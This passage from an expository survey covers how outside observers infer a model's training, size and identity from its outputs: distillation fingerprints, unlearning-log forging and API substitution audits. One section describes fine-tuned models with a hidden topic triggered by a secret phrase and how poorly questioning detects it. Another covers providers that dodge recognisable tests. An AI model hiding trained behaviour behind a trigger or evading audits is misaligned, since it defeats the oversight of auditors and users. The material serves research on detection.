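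A developer can also watermark its model's text in advance, as an author can with web pages. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distils a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters into one with three billion. Students trained on watermarked reasoning did as well on two mathematics tests as a student trained on unmarked reasoning, so no drop in performance would alert someone copying the teacher to the watermark.

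Li takes a different approach that needs no preparation. His factual quiz, which he designed to estimate model size, includes 400 questions so obscure that most models get many of them wrong. If two models both believe that a small museum opened in 1937 when it really opened in 1952, they may have a common origin. He measures this with

similarity = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both answered wrongly

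and leaves out refusals. Pairs from different companies typically score close to zero, with a mean of 0.02. Li treats 0.30 or more as a sign that two models have the same underlying parameters, provided that they also know many of the same facts. He reads 0.10 to 0.30 as a sign of shared ancestry or distillation, and anything lower as consistent with separate training.

| Pair | Both wrong | Similarity | Li's reading |
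|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 0.89 | Shared ancestry |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro | 69 | 0.10 | Shared ancestry |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 0.09 | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0.00 | Retrained |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 48 | 0.02 | Retrained |

The result for Opus 4.1 agrees with Anthropic's description of the model as a post-training update to Opus 4. Most of the other readings are less certain. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 differ by only 0.01 but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, a true matching-error rate of 0.10 would still leave a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of seeing no matching errors in 15 questions. Li calls individual results like these only suggestive, because nobody outside the companies can check them.

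Among about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, a few had surprisingly high scores. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the 21 questions they both missed. If each match had an independent 2% chance, the probability of eight or more would be about four in a billion, so luck is a poor explanation even after so many comparisons.

Explanations other than distillation remain possible. The 2% is an average, and some questions have a tempting wrong answer that many models would choose. Both companies may have trained on the same mistaken web page. The answer key could also be wrong, as it was for some questions before Li cleaned them up. Two models that independently give the correct answer would then appear to share an error.

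The measure is also symmetric, so it can't show which model learned from which, or whether both learned from a third. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against four models from different companies. Li suggests Baidu trained it heavily on a mixture of other models' outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B also resembled several rivals, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because so many people used it to generate training text.

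### Models that give another company's name

Some chat models, when asked what they are, name another company's product, such as ChatGPT. This looks like evidence of distillation. If a developer collected thousands of ChatGPT's answers and forgot to remove those that said they came from ChatGPT, a model trained on them would learn to call itself ChatGPT too.

A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from the web, where people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining text for DeepSeek-V3 came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company did not deliberately add synthetic text. It also reports that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check the claim about intent, but because such text is on the web, a model that gives the wrong name is only weak evidence of how it was supervised.

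The name a model gives for itself is weak evidence of whether it was trained on another model's outputs. A careful distiller would delete every mention of the teacher model's name from the training data, and any developer can put the right name in the system prompt. A model that gives another company's name may even be correct, if a reseller is secretly passing requests to that company's model. Shared errors on obscure facts are more useful to an investigator because they are harder to remove than a name.

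### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what reward would explain an agent's behaviour. Researchers developed it mainly so that a machine could learn a goal from an expert's actions. In late 2024, Zeng and colleagues considered it a promising way to train reasoning models but knew of no evidence that anyone had used it in large-scale reinforcement learning for language models.

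In principle, an outsider could use the same idea to investigate a finished model. Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. If training reaches the best possible balance between the reward, r, and a penalty of strength β, then for any two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(p_A / q_A) − ln(p_B / q_B)]

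where p is a response's probability in the trained model and q its probability in the reference model. Suppose that training raised A from 2% to 8% and left B at 4%. The reward for A must then have been higher by β × ln 4, or about 1.39β.

An observer needs both models' probabilities to do this, and closed services generally don't provide them. The observer also doesn't know β, and real training may stop well short of the optimum or combine several rewards.

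Even a perfect calculation along these lines might not reveal the supervision granularity. A developer can attach any number, φ, to each stage of a solution and change the reward for moving from one stage to the next:

new reward = old reward + φ(next stage) − φ(current stage)

Zeng and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that adding the change in a function φ to each step's reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. The general version also discounts later rewards. Suppose only the final answer is rewarded, so a correct three-step solution earns 0, 0 and 1. If φ is 0 at the start, 0.3 after one step, 0.6 after two and 0 at the end, the new rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A solution with the same first two steps but a wrong answer earns 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6. The totals are still 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the wrong one.

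A model that reached the ideal strategy would therefore behave the same way under either scheme, although one rewards only answers and the other rewards every step. Some other process rewards change which solutions earn the most, such as when human raters give credit for sound steps even if the answer is wrong, and that could affect the outputs. The two schemes may also produce different models in practice because training never reaches the ideal strategy.

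### Guessing a hidden fine-tuning topic

Earlier experiments with classifiers showed that fine-tuning can leave traces in answers to unrelated questions. These traces are much harder to find if the developer has deliberately hidden what the model learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning small open models to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a secret phrase.

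One model, for example, compared language models to basketball stars, but only if the message began with "Your SEP code is" and a number starting with 432. Without the phrase, or with the wrong number, it gave an ordinary answer. The team had trained it to match the original model's behaviour in those cases.

They asked each fine-tuned model 20 varied questions and had another model, o4-mini, guess the training topic from the answers. They also tried asking each model directly what topic it had been trained on, with o4-mini again making the final guess. o4-mini then scored each guess from 1 (little or no connection with the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). The table gives average scores over 100 topics.

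| Model | Direct question | Direct question with phrase | 20 questions | 20 questions with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.79 | 2.12 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 3.28 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 3.12 | 1.82 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 3.40 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 4.09 | 1.55 | 4.62 |

With the phrase, 20 questions were nearly always enough to find the topic. Guesses made without the phrase were usually unrelated to the topic. But the training did not hide every topic completely, since a quarter of the guesses for Qwen3-1.7B based on 20 questions scored 4 or 5 even without the phrase.

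Goel and colleagues also let an agent based on GPT-5.1 send up to 20 messages to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It did worse than the fixed list of questions, probably because the fixed questions were more like those used in fine-tuning and so more likely to trigger the hidden behaviour by accident. Allowing 100 messages for Qwen3-4B did not solve the problem. Someone who knew the form of the phrase could try all 1,000 three-digit codes, but an ordinary observer wouldn't know that there was a phrase.

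Access to the parameters helped a lot. The team trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. Without the secret phrase, this method scored between 4.14 and 4.82 on the same five models. But when the team trained the add-on to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test cases for every model.

In another test, with nothing deliberately hidden, the team fine-tuned models on 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as a report of a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and then tried to recover the headline. Asking for it directly scored 1.00 on both models, the lowest possible mark. Asking twenty differently worded questions about the training data scored 1.98 and 2.25. Using the prompt from the fine-tuning data, "Please generate a short news story", and having o4-mini summarise the result scored 3.65 and 4.11.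 The models readily repeated what they had learned when the request resembled their training, but could hardly describe it when asked.

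## Why outputs can leave training and architecture undetermined

Differences in training data, size or supervision can leave a model's outputs identical, or so similar that an observer could never collect enough of them to tell these causes apart. For example, an observer can't detect hidden fine-tuning by asking ordinary questions if the fine-tuned model answers them just as the original would.

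### Machines that no experiment can separate

The mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out the basic theory in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and its output depends on the state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside.

Suppose machine A has two states and reports whether it has received an even or odd number of signals. Machine B has four states, counts signals in a repeating cycle (0, 1, 2, 3), and reports "even" at 0 and 2 and "odd" at 1 and 3. The two machines respond identically to every series of signals, so no test of their outputs can show whether a machine has two states or four.

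Moore also proved that any finite experiment leaves more than one machine possible, even among machines that behave differently. Machine C might match machine A for the first million signals and then output "even" forever. An experimenter who stops after 1,000 signals can't rule out machine C without outside information, such as a guarantee that the machine has at most ten states.

A generative model chooses its outputs partly at random, but the argument still applies. Let c be one combination of training data, architecture, supervision and serving layer, and let P(y | x, c) be the probability that it returns output y to query x. Two combinations are indistinguishable if

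P(y | x, c₁) = P(y | x, c₂) for every x and y

To compare c₁ and c₂, an observer multiplies the ratios P(y | x, c₁) / P(y | x, c₂) for every recorded query x and answer y. Here every ratio is 1, so the product stays 1 however many queries the observer makes, even if each query depends on earlier answers. The answer y includes response times if the observer records them.

A property is identifiable if it is the same for all combinations of training and architecture that produce the same outputs. The total number of parameters is not identifiable in general. For example, a mixture-of-experts layer with eight identical experts computes exactly what a single expert would, because it adds up the experts' results using weights that sum to one. A dense model containing that one expert gives the same outputs with about an eighth as many parameters in the layer.

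An observer can reasonably dismiss such a wasteful model because no sensible company would ship it, but this relies on knowledge of how engineers build models, not on the outputs. The observer can infer other properties from weaker assumptions. If a model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication and its logits vary in 4,096 independent directions, its hidden dimension must be at least 4,096. The observer can recover the matrix itself only up to an unknown transformation.

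### How much one sign is worth

Competing explanations usually predict slightly different outputs, so the practical question is how far a given observation should shift the observer's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after = odds before × P(sign | explanation 1) / P(sign | explanation 2)

Suppose that 90% of models trained with process rewards check their own work, and that 60% of models trained only on final answers do too. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a model check its work multiplies the odds of process rewards by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the probability of process rewards from 50% to only 60%. If the observer had started at 10%, the probability would rise to 14%.

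The absence of the sign is more informative. It multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

Many weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. With the same two percentages, an observer would need about 20 independent signs, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of process rewards when that explanation is true. But 20 transcripts of one model checking its work are not 20 independent signs, because they all come from the same training.

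Telling two explanations apart takes many queries when their predictions differ only slightly. If a model would refuse 10% of requests under one explanation and 10.5% under another, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct one takes about 34,000 queries on average. The provider could easily update the service in the meantime.

The calculation also covers only the explanations the observer has thought of. Suppose 90% of models trained to imitate another reasoning model check their work too. If all three explanations start out equally likely, seeing the behaviour raises the probability of process rewards from 33% to only 37.5%.

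### One model, several possible training sets

Even someone with a complete copy of a model's parameters may be unable to prove what its developer trained it on. Developers usually train on small groups of examples called minibatches. Each example has a gradient, which indicates how the parameters should change to improve the model's performance on it, and training uses the average:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

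In a model with one parameter, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 would produce the same update as two different examples with gradients of 1 and 5, because both pairs have an average gradient of 3.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) called this kind of substitution forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They considered what happens when someone asks a company to remove their data from a model. The company could keep the model unchanged and rewrite the training log so that every minibatch containing that person's data appears to have contained something else.

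They proved that forging becomes easier as minibatches grow. If μ is the average update over all possible examples and σ² is the variance for a single example, the probability that a minibatch of b examples misses μ by ε or more is at most

σ² / (b ε²)

With large enough minibatches, nearly all updates are close to the mean update μ, whichever examples the minibatches contain. Two separate datasets drawn from the same source can therefore produce nearly the same updates.

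The team tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To hide one image, they assembled random minibatches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to that of the original minibatch. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the parameters differed by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. They concluded that an auditor can't verify unlearning from the final parameters or a log of how they changed, and has to check the procedure itself.

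The proof of this result assumes that the real and forged data come from the same source, so the result applies better to hiding one document than to hiding an entire language. The forger also starts each step from a recorded copy of the real model. Training on the forged data from the beginning could produce quite a different model, because small errors would accumulate.

Critics argue that forgeries are easy to detect. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated real training steps to measure how much rounding alone changes the results. Existing forging methods left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger. The team also considered forgeries that match an update exactly. Infinitely many solutions may exist mathematically, but most are not valid training examples (a pixel, for instance, must have a value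 between 0 and 255). They conjecture that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain assumptions, the volume of data points that match a given gradient to within ε is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, a tenfold stricter tolerance reduces this limit by a factor of 100,000. They argue that a forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could spot with statistical tests. Between them, the two papers suggest that a forger has to choose between ordinary data that matches too loosely and precise matches that look strange.

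These criticisms are convincing for an auditor who has the training log. But an outside observer sees only sampled text or pictures, where a discrepancy far larger than rounding error may still be much too small to detect.

### When no single picture matters

In 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in *Nature Communications* of how much a generated picture depends on each item in the training data. Testing this directly would mean removing each item in turn, retraining the generator and making the picture again, which would take far too much computation.

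MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes "diffusion ensembles", which the researchers built to avoid retraining. Each ensemble combines many smaller components, each trained on a different slice of the data. If only two components were trained on a particular photograph, switching them off leaves a generator that was never trained on it. This removes the photograph's influence exactly, whereas earlier methods only estimated an item's influence. The same procedure can remove everything by one artist.

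For each generated picture, the team measured what it calls the counterfactual radius:

radius = largest distance between the picture and any version made with one item removed

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. As the number of training images, n, increased, the radius shrank according to an inverse power law, roughly

radius ≈ C / n^k

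for some positive constants C and k. If k were 0.5, for example, a training set 100 times as large would reduce the radius to a tenth. The researchers call this attribution decay. It appeared whether they compared pixels or the meaning of the pictures.

The decay persisted when the team removed a fixed fraction of the data each time, so it does not seem to arise only because one image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but 0.0006% of a set of 160,000. Ensembles may behave differently from normal generators. Here, their pictures scored about as well as those of 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data, although the ensembles did poorly with small datasets. The decay also appeared when the team retrained 1,282 separate models at small scale without the ensemble method.

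One model in the study was trained on public-domain works by 744 artists. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, shows one of its pictures beside the versions the model would have made with each artist's work left out in turn.

If a generator makes nearly the same picture with or without a certain painting in its training data, an observer can't tell from that picture whether the painting was there. Attribution decay is therefore a measured case of outputs leaving training data undetermined. The observer can still look for other traces. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, a single exposure to a document left a slight effect that the researchers could detect by averaging over many documents.

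The finding also concerns removing only one item at a time. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph that a generator reproduces, removing either copy may change nothing, while removing both would change the output. Yavuz reports a related point from Dai, who thinks a generator trained without any of David Hockney's work might still produce something similar to his *A Bigger Splash* if its data included parodies or glimpses of the painting. A small radius therefore shows that no single item was necessary, but the training data as a whole still determines what the generator can draw.

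Whether a picture depends on one painting is a separate question from whether the developer copied that painting to train the model. This distinction matters for the legal argument that some people draw from the study. Gifford thinks the study raises questions about fair use and about how to pay artists whose individual influence on a picture is undetectable. Dai told Yavuz it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

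Semafor's headline *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) is broader than the evidence. The researchers studied only diffusion models, and MIT describes the question as open for language models. Language models can reproduce whole books, and removing every copy of such a book from the training data would surely change the output.

### What the serving layer adds

The discussion so far has assumed that output comes straight from the model. A commercial service first passes it through a serving layer, and some of that layer's effects can easily be mistaken for properties of the model.

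| Part of the serving layer | Effect on outputs | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Supplies a name, date or style | The model learned these in training |
| Search tool | Supplies recent or obscure facts | The model is larger or its data newer than it is |
| Refusals and filters | Hide facts and quotations | The training data lacked them |
| Routing | Sends questions to different models | One model of intermediate size answered everything |
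| Compression | Slightly changes token probabilities | The provider has substituted another model |
| Silent update | Changes answers during a study | The observer's prompts caused the difference |

Routing questions among several models can produce evidence for a model that doesn't exist. Suppose a service sends 60% of factual questions to a small model that knows 20% of the answers, and the rest to a large one that knows 80%. The overall score is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%, or 44%, which looks like the score of a single medium-sized model. Repeating each question would expose the mixture if the service chose between the models at random, but not if it always sent the same question to the same model.

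Alterations of some kind are common even when the model's weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared Llama models on commercial services with the weights that Meta had released. They sent the same prompts to both and counted the positions at which two completions had the same token. If two completions from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but completions from different sources match at nine, the distance is

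12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If the distance were zero, this test would detect no difference. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints tested differed from Meta's weights. The simulations used a 5% false-alarm rate, at which one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail by chance, so chance alone can't explain 11 failures. Some endpoints were further from the reference than a different language model would have been.

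This doesn't show that the providers were cheating, because compression, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling software could also cause a difference. It is still a problem for anyone who calibrates on hosted open models, because they would be fitting their rule to the original model's published size and an altered version's outputs.

Training a model on one kind of text can also change how it writes other kinds. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia text changed enough for the test to detect. So a change in a model's general writing doesn't show that the developer trained it on more general writing.

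### Allowing for honest differences

To decide whether an endpoint is suspicious, an observer has to know how much honest providers vary. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each response is to it:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

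A token's surprisal is its negative logprob. If a response has a total surprisal of 58, and the model's own responses average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the response's z-score is 3.6.

A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model makes some responses look out of place. The method therefore adjusts a single temperature until the batch looks normal overall, then counts the responses with z above 3. To set the limit for that count, the team simulated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most permissive result.

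The team tested the method on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. Its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. When a substitute supplied 10% of 200 responses, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

One of the failures shows how much the serving layer matters. The team obtained the substitute model, the older Qwen3.6-27B, from two services with their default settings. The method detected 10% substitution 69% of the time when the responses came from one service, and never when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate to 93% for the first service but left it at zero for the developer's platform. Since both services offered the same model by name, the difference presumably came from how they ran it.

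The choice of legitimate configurations matters just as much. The developer's own service for Qwen discourages the model from reusing tokens. If the list of legitimate configurations had left out such penalties, the audit would have flagged the developer's genuine model as a fake. But a longer list makes the test more tolerant, because the outputs can distinguish less when more explanations count as innocent. With the same list, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues never detected 10% substitution on short responses.

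### Providers that try to hide

Unlike accidental differences, a deceptive provider can adapt to the observer's methods. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that compress the model, substitute another for randomly chosen requests, evade known benchmarks or limit the information they return. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5. For some endpoints, the audit found evidence consistent with false claims about the model.

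Random substitution dilutes the evidence. If the provider uses a substitute for a fraction ρ of requests, the observer sees

(1 − ρ) × advertised model + ρ × substitute

With ρ at 10%, the average difference is a tenth as large, and a test that compares averages needs about 100 times as many samples to find it. A test that looks for individual giveaways suffers less. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the formula

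queries needed = ln(1 / δ) / (ρ q)

where q is the chance that one response from the substitute gives it away and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. For a small Qwen model that the researchers had compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 4, q was 0.42 on prompts with many possible answers. If the provider used the compressed version for 10% of requests, 72 queries would give a 95% chance of at least one giveaway. On prompts with few possible answers, q was only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05.

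If a provider could recognise every test and answer it with the advertised model, no test of the outputs would work. An observer can make tests harder to recognise by making them look like ordinary customer traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one such method, which sends each prompt only once and works with natural questions.

A provider can easily make a model seem to know less than it does, by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers, but can't make it recite facts it never stored unless a search tool or a larger model supplies them. Similarly, a provider can delay a response at will but can't make its hardware run faster. Concealment is therefore a bigger problem for a point estimate of a model's size than for a lower bound. Nikolić reports lower bounds and also assumes that the provider isn't deliberately distorting the signal.

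### Studies that rule out more explanations

Better study design can't separate explanations that predict identical outputs, but it can rule out many that merely look similar.

Researchers need cases in which they know the truth. The substitution tests in *API-TAIL* provide such cases because the team mixed the responses itself. The 26 endpoints classified as honest are less certain. The team relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short test of whether the endpoints applied the requested settings, so a dishonest provider could have been among them.

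Random assignment, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, can also help researchers who study architecture. If all the diffusion generators in a calibration set were trained on photographs and all the autoregressive ones on illustrations, a classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting photographic texture, without learning anything about architecture. If researchers instead assign training collections to architectures at random, texture no longer predicts architecture. Cost mostly limits such experiments to small models.

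Tests should also leave whole model families out of the calibration set. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 language models, those from the same family wrote more similar text than those of similar size. Their test distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version only 75% of the time, but it distinguished models from different families every time. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also notes that models with similar architectures or training objectives can behave very similarly. If researchers hold back one Llama model but calibrate on others, a correct prediction may show only that the method recognised the Llama family.

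Even reasonable choices about how to analyse results can change the answer. Estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on how the test was scored and the line fitted. A researcher who tries 12 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 46% chance of getting at least one. *API-TAIL* fixed its configurations, thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the responses it had collected from commercial services. It also redrew the calibration samples 20 times to check that its conclusions about false alarms didn't depend on which samples were drawn.

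A published range is useful only if it reflects these uncertainties. Researchers can check this by predicting the properties of model families they left out when fitting the method. If their 90% ranges contain the true value for only six families out of ten, the ranges are probably too narrow. When several explanations fit the outputs equally well, a researcher can report the full set of values they allow, even if that set is wide.

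### Beyond the calibration set

All these precautions work best for hidden models that resemble the known ones. The largest commercial models may be bigger than any open model, so observers may have to extend a fitted curve beyond their data.

Suppose that open models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 30%, 50% and 70% on a factual quiz. A straight line fits perfectly, with 20 more points for every tenfold increase in size. An S-shaped curve that levels off towards 100% also fits perfectly:

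ln(score / (1 − score)) = 0.847 × (log₁₀ N − 1)

with N in billions. A hidden model now scores 90%. The line gives it 1 trillion parameters, while the curve gives it 3.9 trillion. Adding more open models between 1 and 100 billion would do little to settle which is right if they all lay close to both.

The usual statistical error margins don't cover this risk, because they are valid only if the researcher has chosen the right kind of curve. A more demanding check is to fit the rule to the smaller open models and use it to predict the largest ones. This shows how quickly the errors grow as the predictions move away from the data. Even a good result justifies extending the rule only modestly, perhaps to models a few times larger.

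Applying the attribution decay result to commercial art generators requires a much longer extrapolation. Dai and Gifford's largest training sets had a little over 160,000 images, while Yavuz describes art generators as relying on billions, at least several thousand times as many. The power law may well hold at that scale. But commercial collections also contain far more duplicates of famous pictures than a curated set does, and a generator trained on thousands of copies of one picture may reproduce it closely.
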